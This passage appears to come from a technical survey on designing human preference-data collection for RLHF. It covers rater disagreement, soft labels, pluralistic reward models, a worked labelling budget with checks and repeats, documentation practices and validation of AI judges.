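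The evidence for what caused these disputes is weaker than it looks. The researchers inferred the causes from the responses and didn't ask the raters. They also examined only disputed pairs. Many undisputed pairs probably differ in length too, so without comparing the two groups we can't tell how often length caused a dispute. No one judged the pairs a second time, so some apparent differences in taste may have been indecision. The table is best read as a list of ways disputed responses differ.

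Later work puts more emphasis on chance and on the question raters are asked. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts causes of disagreement by source (the data, the task or the rater) and by whether the resulting variation is systematic or random. These sources can interact, as when people from different backgrounds read an ambiguous sentence differently. *Who and What?* (2026) finds that much of the variation in text labels comes from how individuals respond to particular items, more than from raters' recorded characteristics or the items alone. This variation corresponds to the w term in the mixed-effects model. The finding suggests that a developer can't replace individual raters with categories such as age or education.

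Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, ask whether raters have a preference to report. They distinguish genuine preferences from answers given without any opinion, opinions made up on the spot, and measurement faults. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbots, one rater scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They found 44 cases in the dataset where someone scored an identical response at least 15 points apart, and attributed 57% of these to having no opinion and 32% to opinions made up on the spot. Those percentages cover only the inconsistent cases, so they don't show that most ratings lack a genuine preference.

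In a second dataset, where raters scored how harmful prompts were, leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters had scored the prompts about 13 points out of 100 more harmful. The scale may explain part of this difference, since a person who scores nearly everything between 90 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering raters by consistency can therefore change whose views count, even if it also removes noise.

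Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that a retest cannot show whether raters understand the question in the same way. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, yet both could repeat their choices perfectly. The remedy is to rewrite the question, since a model that gives each rater a separate score would preserve the misunderstanding.

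### Two populations behind a 60–40 split

Suppose 60% of raters choose a concise response A and 40% choose a detailed response B. This split could arise because nobody has a firm view and each person picks A with 60% probability every time, or because 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B.

| Judgments collected | Result | Everyone uncertain | Two firm groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label | A | 60% | 60% |
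| | B | 40% | 40% |
| Two labels from different people | Both A | 36% | 36% |
| | One of each | 48% | 48% |
| | Both B | 16% | 16% |
| Two labels from the same person | Both A | 36% | 60% |
| | One of each | 48% | 0% |
| | Both B | 16% | 40% |

Distinguishing these two populations requires asking the same people to judge the pair again. A new rater is equally likely to choose A in either population, so even a thousand labels from a thousand different people would not show which population they came from.

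Real raters hold their preferences less firmly. Suppose 62.5% of people choose A nine times out of ten, and the rest choose B nine times out of ten. The overall split is still 60–40, but people repeat their own choice 82% of the time, compared with 52% if everyone chose A 60% of the time. About 19 people judging the pair twice would be enough to detect that difference with 80% power, provided they don't remember their first answers.

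Similar pairs can partly replace exact repeats. If people who choose a concise answer about Everest also tend to choose a concise answer about volcanoes, they probably have a stable preference for brevity. The developer can see this only if the data link each label to its rater, and an anonymous ID is enough for that.

Raters can make the same choice consistently and still be wrong. If 60% of raters choose the long Everest answer because they don't know the right boiling point, they will probably choose it again next week. The developer could check for this by telling them the correct temperature and asking again. Those who switch had made a mistake, while those who keep their choice apparently value the explanation more than the correct temperature.

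### Majority votes, vote shares and separate scores

The simplest treatment is to train on the majority's choice, which turns a 60–40 split into a plain win for A. The developer can instead use the share of raters who chose each side, known as a soft label. If s is the share who chose A, the loss is

−s log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − s) log σ(r_B − r_A)

This is the Bradley–Terry loss averaged over the individual votes, so a 60–40 split again gives a best-fitting gap of 0.41.

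Zhang and colleagues compared reward models trained on majority votes with models trained on all the votes. On MultiPref, both predicted individual raters' choices about equally well (66.3% and 64.8% accuracy, respectively). Training on all the votes made the predictions less confident, but it didn't make disputed pairs easier to identify. With either kind of training, using the gap between the two responses' scores to pick out disputed pairs did slightly worse than chance. A single gap can't distinguish two responses that everyone finds equal from two that raters strongly disagree about.

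The alternative model predicts a mean and a spread for each response. In this model, raters call a tie if the difference between the two responses is within half a point of zero, and report a strong preference if it exceeds 1.5 points. Suppose the average difference is zero. With a standard deviation of 0.5, 68% of raters call a tie and almost none have a strong preference. With a standard deviation of 2, only 20% call a tie and 45% have a strong preference either way. The model was just as accurate, at 66.4%. Given one disputed and one undisputed pair, it identified the disputed one 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a modest improvement, and the spread doesn't show whether the same people would disagree again.

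Even when soft labels accurately record how raters split, the next stage of training can nearly eliminate the minority's preference. Under the RLHF formula given earlier, each response gets a weight proportional to exp(r/β). Suppose raters favor A over B by 60% to 40%, and the reward model reflects this by scoring A 0.41 higher. If the model starts out equally likely to give either response and β is 0.1, it gives A about 98% of the time after training.

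*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* replaces the single reward model with a weighted set of them. The set is calibrated if, whenever 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the models that score A higher carry 60% of the weight. The developer can train a separate chatbot on each reward model, then show users answers from several chatbots, let them choose a chatbot, or pick one at random in proportion to its weight.

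Finding a perfectly calibrated set can be computationally intractable, but a fairly small set provably comes close. To see why in a simplified case, suppose we could copy the preferences of 25 randomly chosen people. The share of them who prefer A would typically be within about ten percentage points of the public's share. In experiments, sets of reward models matched the vote shares better than the best possible single ranking did. This is a weak test, because a single ranking has to give A either all of the vote or none of it. A Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 60% share, but the set adds several points of view, each consistent from one prompt to the next.

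Those points of view may not belong to any real people. Suppose half of all raters prefer concise answers to detailed ones, and half prefer a formal tone to a friendly one. The raters who prefer concise answers may be the same ones who prefer a formal tone, or the ones who prefer a friendly tone. Either way, the votes split 50–50 on both questions. As the researchers stress, we can't tell from vote shares which groups exist without a record of who gave which label.

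Rater-specific models use that record, but they interpret it in different ways. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) estimates each rater's quality along with the scores. A simple model of this kind multiplies the gap between the scores by a reliability number for each rater:

P(rater i chooses A) = σ(q_i(r_A − r_B))

A person who guesses gets a q near zero, but a careful person with minority preferences may get one too, because the model assumes that everyone is trying to report the same scores. A model with a personal taste term, such as b_i above, would instead estimate this person's preference for brevity. By choosing between the two models, the developer therefore decides whether to treat dissent as error.

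Grouping raters is a compromise when each has given few labels. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups people by how often they agree, using only anonymous rater IDs, though its data are subjective labels for texts, not preferences. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) gives each clinician separate parameters in a Bradley–Terry model and uses clinicians' answers to other questions to stabilize the estimates. These methods require each person to judge enough items, preferably including some that others also judge, so they can't be used on a dataset with one anonymous label per pair.

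### Average the views or keep them apart

Averaging is easiest to justify when people share a standard but apply it imperfectly, because their errors partly cancel. The Dutch averages show how precise the result can be. A single chatbot also has to answer users it knows nothing about, and the average view is a defensible guess at theirs. Splitting the raters into groups leaves fewer labels for each group, so a developer may end up modelling noise. Personalized systems can also reinforce what users already believe, which is why *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* keeps its sets small.

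Supporters of keeping raters' views separate reply that an average may suit nobody. If 60% of users want two sentences and 40% want a page, half a page could disappoint them all. Always choosing the majority's favourite is no fairer, because people with unusual tastes lose on every prompt. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that two views can't both be right. For example, two raters in MultiPref preferred different answers to whether a language model would need a body to be sentient. One preferred a plain no and the other preferred the answer that the question is open, and neither was necessarily mistaken.

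Averaging with an AI judge can hide such differences altogether. In the study of short stories, readers gave 55.2% of their votes to models trained to reason before answering, while the AI judge favoured those models in 98.3% of pairs. Part of the gap arises because the judge always chose the higher-scoring story, however small the lead. But it also favoured DeepSeek-R1 over DeepSeek-V3 in 95% of pairs, although readers gave R1 only 42.9% of their votes.

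The two positions conflict less if the developer first finds out what kind of disagreement a subject produces. When raters can't repeat their own choices, they have no stable views to keep apart, so averaging makes sense. When they repeat their choices but change them on learning a fact, the developer should give raters that fact. A developer has good reason to keep separate scores only when raters repeat their choices, still differ once they know the relevant facts, and read the question the same way. Even then, separate scores help only if the system can offer users a choice or find out what they want, which is easy with length or tone. But the developer usually has to settle on one policy for whether to refuse a dangerous request, and the raters' split shows how many people that policy will displease.

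## A worked design for collecting comparisons

Suppose a developer can pay for 30,000 judgments of a general assistant's responses, to train a reward model and then test it. Most of the prompts are everyday requests, like the question about boiling water on Everest, but a fifth require specialist knowledge of medicine or programming. If each judgment takes four minutes, the work takes 2,000 hours, or 20 hours each for 100 raters.

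### Dividing the budget

| Part | Judgments | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 2,000 | 200 pairs, ten raters each |
| Test set | 5,000 | 1,000 pairs, five raters each |
| Attention checks | 1,500 | About 15 per rater |
| Repeats | 1,500 | 300 during the pilot, 1,200 later |
| Training | 20,000 | 14,000 pairs once, 3,000 of them twice more |

The sizes are judgments about what is worth paying for. Ten raters per pair would be wasteful in training data, but the pilot needs that many to show what kinds of disagreement the project will face. If the public were evenly divided on a pair, all ten raters would agree only about once in 500 times, so a unanimous vote is good evidence of a clear preference. Half of the pilot pairs should come from medicine and programming, because the most expensive open question is who should judge those. Three specialists and seven other raters can judge each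 of those pairs. The developer should send out the first 50 pairs early and fix whatever confuses the raters. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for reward models that handle images, refined its instructions over several pilot rounds.

Five labels per test pair is the most debatable choice. If single labels are right 75% of the time, a majority of five is right 90% of the time. Suppose two reward models disagree on 10% of the pairs. The earlier sample-size formula then shows that 1,000 pairs with five labels each can detect a lead of about 3.5 percentage points with 80% power, while 5,000 pairs with one label each can detect a lead of 2.5. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) recommends one rating per item for ranking translation systems on a fixed budget. The developer here accepts a minimum detectable lead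 one point larger to find out which pairs people dispute and whether the reward model is less confident about them.

The 1,500 repeats together are enough to estimate the overall reversal rate to within about three percentage points, but the twelve or fifteen from each rater are too few to show much about that rater. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that even a small set of repeated items is worth its cost, and they had trouble finding datasets that contained any.

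Most of the training pairs get one label because labeling a new pair usually improves a reward model more than adding a second label to an existing pair. That is still an inference for preference data. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which used collections of emotion labels, spreading a budget over more items beat concentrating it on fewer in all 15 comparisons, and significantly so in 14.

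### The decisions in order

| Decision | Choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Question wording | "Which answer would you rather receive?", with written priorities and web search | Guidelines and tools tested on preference data; wording inferred from linguistics |
| Response format | "Much better" or "slightly better" for either response | Tested on preference data, with mixed results |
| Tie option | "No difference that matters", and a separate "I can't judge" | Ties tested on preference data; "can't judge" inferred from surveys |
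| Pairing | Natural pairs, with some matched pairs in the test set | Inferred from linguistics |
| Screen position | Each response on the left half the time | Inferred from linguistics |
| Assignment | Random within a subject, with equal workloads and specialists where needed | Inferred from linguistics and translation ratings |
| Practice | Ten pairs that don't count | Inferred from linguistics |
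| Exclusion | At least 12 of 15 disguised checks correct | Disguised checks tested on preference data; pass mark a judgment of cost |
| Extra labels | 2,000 suspicious pairs and 1,000 random ones | Judgment of cost |

### What raters read and answer

The question shouldn't mention what the developer is studying. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the request itself was neutral, but just before it participants read that the responses differed in how they used memory, which may have led them to look for references to themselves.

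Raters can use written priorities to settle conflicts that the question leaves open. In the guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. They also told raters to weigh errors by their effect instead of counting them. For example, an answer that names the right winner of a football tournament but the wrong date and city is better than one that gets only the winner wrong. Under these guidelines, raters should mark the short Everest answer "much better" because the long one contains a major mistake.

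One experiment supports giving raters this kind of help. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the same people labelled three similar sets of pairs. When they saw guidelines and a description of what mattered in each prompt, the resulting reward model scored 1.1 points higher than when they saw only the conversation and the two responses. When they could also consult search engines and AI models, the gain was 3.2 points. Some of that gain may reflect the AI models' judgment rather than the raters'. Like HelpSteer3-Preference, this plan allows web search but bans AI tools, even if that means a smaller gain.

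Two strengths of preference are enough to start with, since the pilot will show whether raters can use even those consistently. Raters also need a tie option. HelpSteer3-Preference had none, and raters who thought two responses were tied had to mark the shorter one as "slightly better". Those labels can't be distinguished from real slight preferences, so the reward model learns that shorter is better whenever quality is equal. Favoring the shorter response may be sensible, but the developer can apply that rule later if the data record ties.

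*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gave raters a tie option and a fourth answer, "Both bad / cannot judge", which doesn't show whether the responses were bad or the rater couldn't judge them. The design in this section records these separately. If a rater chooses "I can't judge", the pair goes to someone else. Raters mark serious errors with a checkbox beside each response, so the developer also learns when both are bad. Ghafouri and colleagues point to surveys in which adding "I don't know" dramatically changed the distribution of answers.

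### Which pairs, and who judges them

For training, the developer samples two of the assistant's responses to each prompt. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that it was better to label pairs with close predicted scores and to spend more of the budget in early rounds of training. But the study used simulated labels, and its cost calculation ignored the extra effort that close pairs may take. A cautious plan is to choose half of the 14,000 pairs for their close predicted scores and half at random.

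In the test set, 800 pairs are natural and 200 are built from 100 prompts. Each prompt has a short correct answer and two versions of a longer one, identical except that one contains a planted error. Five raters compare the short answer with the correct long one, and five others compare it with the faulty one, so nobody sees both long versions. If the long answer wins 60% of the time when it is correct and 55% when it is wrong, raters are mostly missing the error.

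Riley and colleagues tested ways of assigning raters by drawing many simulated studies from nearly 140,000 ratings of translated passages. They measured how often a repeated study preserved every significant ranking from the first. Equal workloads made rankings more stable because no single rater's habits could dominate. Workloads will usually be unequal if a platform lets fast workers take as many pairs as they like, so the developer has to limit the number of pairs per worker.

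With 100 raters, each gives about 300 judgments, enough to estimate how that person uses ties and strength ratings. HelpSteer3-Preference involved more than 6,400 people, or roughly 19 to 32 labels each for the pairs it released. A larger group represents more points of view but provides less data on each rater. *ResponseRank* (2025), a study of learning from strength of preference, needed several comparisons from each rater, so it sampled the data rater by rater. Picking comparisons at random could have left some people with only one.

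### Practice, checks and exclusions

The ten practice pairs should include clear examples of "slightly better", "much better" and a tie. After the practice, training pairs, test pairs, checks and repeats appear in mixed order, and topics alternate, so that tiredness doesn't affect one part of the data more than another.

The checks are ordinary-looking pairs with an obvious winner. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tested such pairs on paid online raters and found that they were better than the usual instructed checks at revealing how people were working. Liu and colleagues also propose paying a bonus to raters who pass. In their model, raters decide how hard to work after seeing the terms, and the company's loss from not observing their effort shrinks as 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks. Quadrupling the checks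 cuts the loss by somewhat more than half, which is too little to justify the expense once checks already take up 5% of the budget.

Liu and colleagues chose their check pairs with the help of a reward model. The developer can rely less on a model's scores by using the pilot pairs on which all ten raters agreed. The developer should remove any pair whose winner depends on style, or the checks may exclude people with unusual preferences. If passing requires at least 12 of 15 correct answers, someone who guesses has less than a 2% chance of passing, and an attentive rater with a 5% chance of missing each check has about a 0.5% chance of failing.

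Before the main collection, the developer writes down the pass mark, the minimum reading time for each length of response, and what happens to an excluded rater's labels. Raters aren't excluded for reversing their own choices, because even careful raters will reverse more often if they see many close pairs.

### Which pairs get more labels

After the first 14,000 labels, the developer trains a temporary reward model and uses it to predict labels for pairs it wasn't trained on. The developer then assigns two more raters to each of the 2,000 pairs whose labels were least likely according to the model, and to each of 1,000 random pairs.

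If labels are right 75% of the time, adding two more votes to each random pair corrects about 14% of the labels and makes about 5% wrong. If half of the suspicious labels are wrong and new votes are still 75% accurate, adding two votes corrects 28% and makes 3% wrong. The new votes will probably be less accurate on the suspicious pairs, which may have been flagged because they are hard. The random pairs show whether the temporary model finds mistakes or just flags opinions it hasn't learned.

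Asking for the third label only when the first two disagree would save money. At 75% accuracy, two raters disagree on 37.5% of pairs, so the same 6,000 extra judgments would cover about 4,360 pairs instead of 3,000, with the same majority on each. But many pairs would be recorded as two to nil when a third rater would have dissented. The plan is to collect all three labels because training uses the separate votes and needs an accurate record of disagreement. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, the second extra label improved predictions only about a third as much as the first, so a developer who doesn't need majorities could give 6,000 pairs one extra label each.

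### How the pilot could change the plan

Suppose that a few days after the pilot, its raters repeat 300 judgments, half of them with the two responses swapped left to right on the screen. They reverse 40% of their "slightly better" choices and 10% of their "much better" ones. These figures are invented, but the 40% is close to what *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found.

The developer should first check whether screen position affects the choices. If raters reverse 20% of their slight preferences when a pair is repeated in the same layout and 60% when the responses swap sides, many of them are choosing by side of the screen. The developer should then change the interface, perhaps by showing the responses one after the other before the comparison. If raters reverse about 40% in both cases, their slight preferences are unstable.

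By the earlier approximation, a label that is right with probability p is worth (2p − 1)² perfect labels. If a rater's two answers are independent and d is the share of choices reversed, then

value of a label = 1 − 2d

A slight choice is therefore worth 0.2 of a perfect label and a strong one 0.8. These values account only for repeatability, not for errors that a rater makes every time. In this approximation, the best weight for a label is proportional to 2p − 1, the square root of its value, so strong choices should count about twice as much as slight ones. The developer should also select fewer close pairs, perhaps a quarter of the training set instead of half. If the reversal rate for slight choices were 50%, they would be worth nothing and should count as ties.

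A second result, how often raters agree on the specialist pairs, could change who judges them. Suppose specialists agree with one another on 78% of these pairs, and untrained raters agree with a specialist on 60%. If errors are independent, specialists are right about 87% of the time and untrained raters about 63%. One specialist's label then gives about as much information as eight labels from untrained raters.

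If specialists cost five times as much, they are the better buy, but the budget of 20,000 ordinary labels can't cover them for all 2,800 specialist training pairs. Those labels would cost as much as 14,000 ordinary ones, and the other 11,200 pairs also need labels. The developer could halve the number of specialist pairs to 1,400 and cut the extra labels from 6,000 to 1,800. Even so, the 1,400 specialist labels would be about four times as useful as 2,800 untrained ones.

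Other results would call for different changes:

| Invented pilot result | Likely reason | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Some raters call ties on 2% of pairs, others on 50% | The definition of a tie is unclear | Add examples of ties and estimate a threshold for each rater |
| Raters repeat 85% of their choices but match others on only 65% | Lasting differences in taste or knowledge | Tell raters the relevant facts and ask again; if they still differ, have the same people judge overlapping sets of pairs |
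| Raters miss half of the planted errors | Too little time or checking | Pay for more time per pair and ask a separate question about facts |

### What the documentation should report

Other researchers can judge the labels only if they know how the developer collected them. The first column below is a short list of what to report, and the other columns compare it with two recent collections, HelpSteer3-Preference from 2025 and the comparisons behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* from 2026.

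| What to report | HelpSteer3-Preference | Memory comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Question, answer options and guidelines | In full | In full |
| Source of prompts and responses, and how pairs were chosen | Public chat logs; 17 models | Participants' own queries; three models; 15 pairs picked from 100 for large differences |
| Who judged, and their pay | Countries and qualifications; how pay was set, but no amounts | 87 people recruited online at $14 an hour |
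| Labels per pair | Three to five | One |
| Exclusion rules and numbers removed | Rules only | 151 of 972 judgments, some for unspecified "abnormal" behaviour |
| Agreement before and after exclusions | After only | Not applicable |
| Repeats by the same rater | None | 75, from ten people |
| Screen position | Average preference close to zero | Not described |
| Time per judgment, breaks and order of work | Not reported | About 30 minutes for the whole task |

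Wang and colleagues' documentation is unusually thorough, but their main agreement figure, a weighted kappa of 0.89, shows why the sixth row matters. They kept the three most similar labels for each pair, dropped pairs where even those three differed widely, and then measured agreement. If five raters had simply chosen between A and B, this procedure would have produced perfect agreement even if they had all guessed, because at least three of the five choices must match. Using six levels of strength weakens this effect, but the figure still doesn't measure how often two raters agreed before any labels were discarded.

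*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* does not report the screen positions of the responses. In both examples it prints, the response written without memories is Response A. If that was the usual arrangement, any tendency to choose the first response would have looked like a dislike of personalization.

Working conditions belong on the list because, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, stress or distressing material may shift what raters prefer. Raters who work under the same conditions may shift in the same direction, so averaging wouldn't remove the effect. They offer this as a hypothesis, but public datasets usually lack the information needed to test it, such as what a rater saw earlier, how long they had worked and when they took breaks. Dataset publishers should also release every label, including those they excluded, with an anonymous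 rater ID.

Companies disclose much less about the data behind their own products. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) searched Google's reports on early Gemini models and found no statement of how much human preference data there was or whether Google had filtered it.

### If the labels are meant to check an AI judge

A developer who wants to know whether an existing AI judge can stand in for people doesn't need training pairs. After the pilot, checks and repeats, 25,000 judgments remain for the test set. The best way to divide them depends on what the judge has to get right.

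If the judge only has to pick winners, many pairs with a few raters each work best, such as 5,000 pairs with five raters. If it also has to predict how divided people are, each pair needs many more raters. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons of two models against human ratings. With 1,000 items, it took at least 25 raters per item to show a significant difference in the models' average error, which would use all 25,000 available judgments. When the measure was the number of items each model won, more items with fewer raters worked better. Accounting for each rater's habits across items can further increase the best number of raters. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, this raised the best number per item from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another.

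With 25 raters per pair, the developer can compare the judge with a typical person by checking how often each rater, and the judge, agrees with the majority of the other 24 raters. Suppose raters match that majority on 72% of pairs on average and the judge matches it on 76%. The judge then predicts the majority better than the average rater does, but it may still do worse than a panel, because its biases don't cancel out.

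The developer should also retest the AI judge. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) had AI judges score the same 16 responses to each of 100 prompts ten times. Scores switched between above and below the group's average in 18.6% of cases, or 11.8% when a program also checked requirements such as word counts. The developer should also show the judge every pair in both orders, though a judge that chooses consistently can still disagree with users. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the judge made the same choice in both orders for 77.7% of pairs, but agreed with the user on only 60.2% of those.

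The pairs for this test should be a random sample of those the judge will compare in use, without favoring close ones. The developer should use a few hundred of them to adjust the judge's instructions and leave the rest untouched until the final test, because a judge tuned on its own test pairs will look better than it is.
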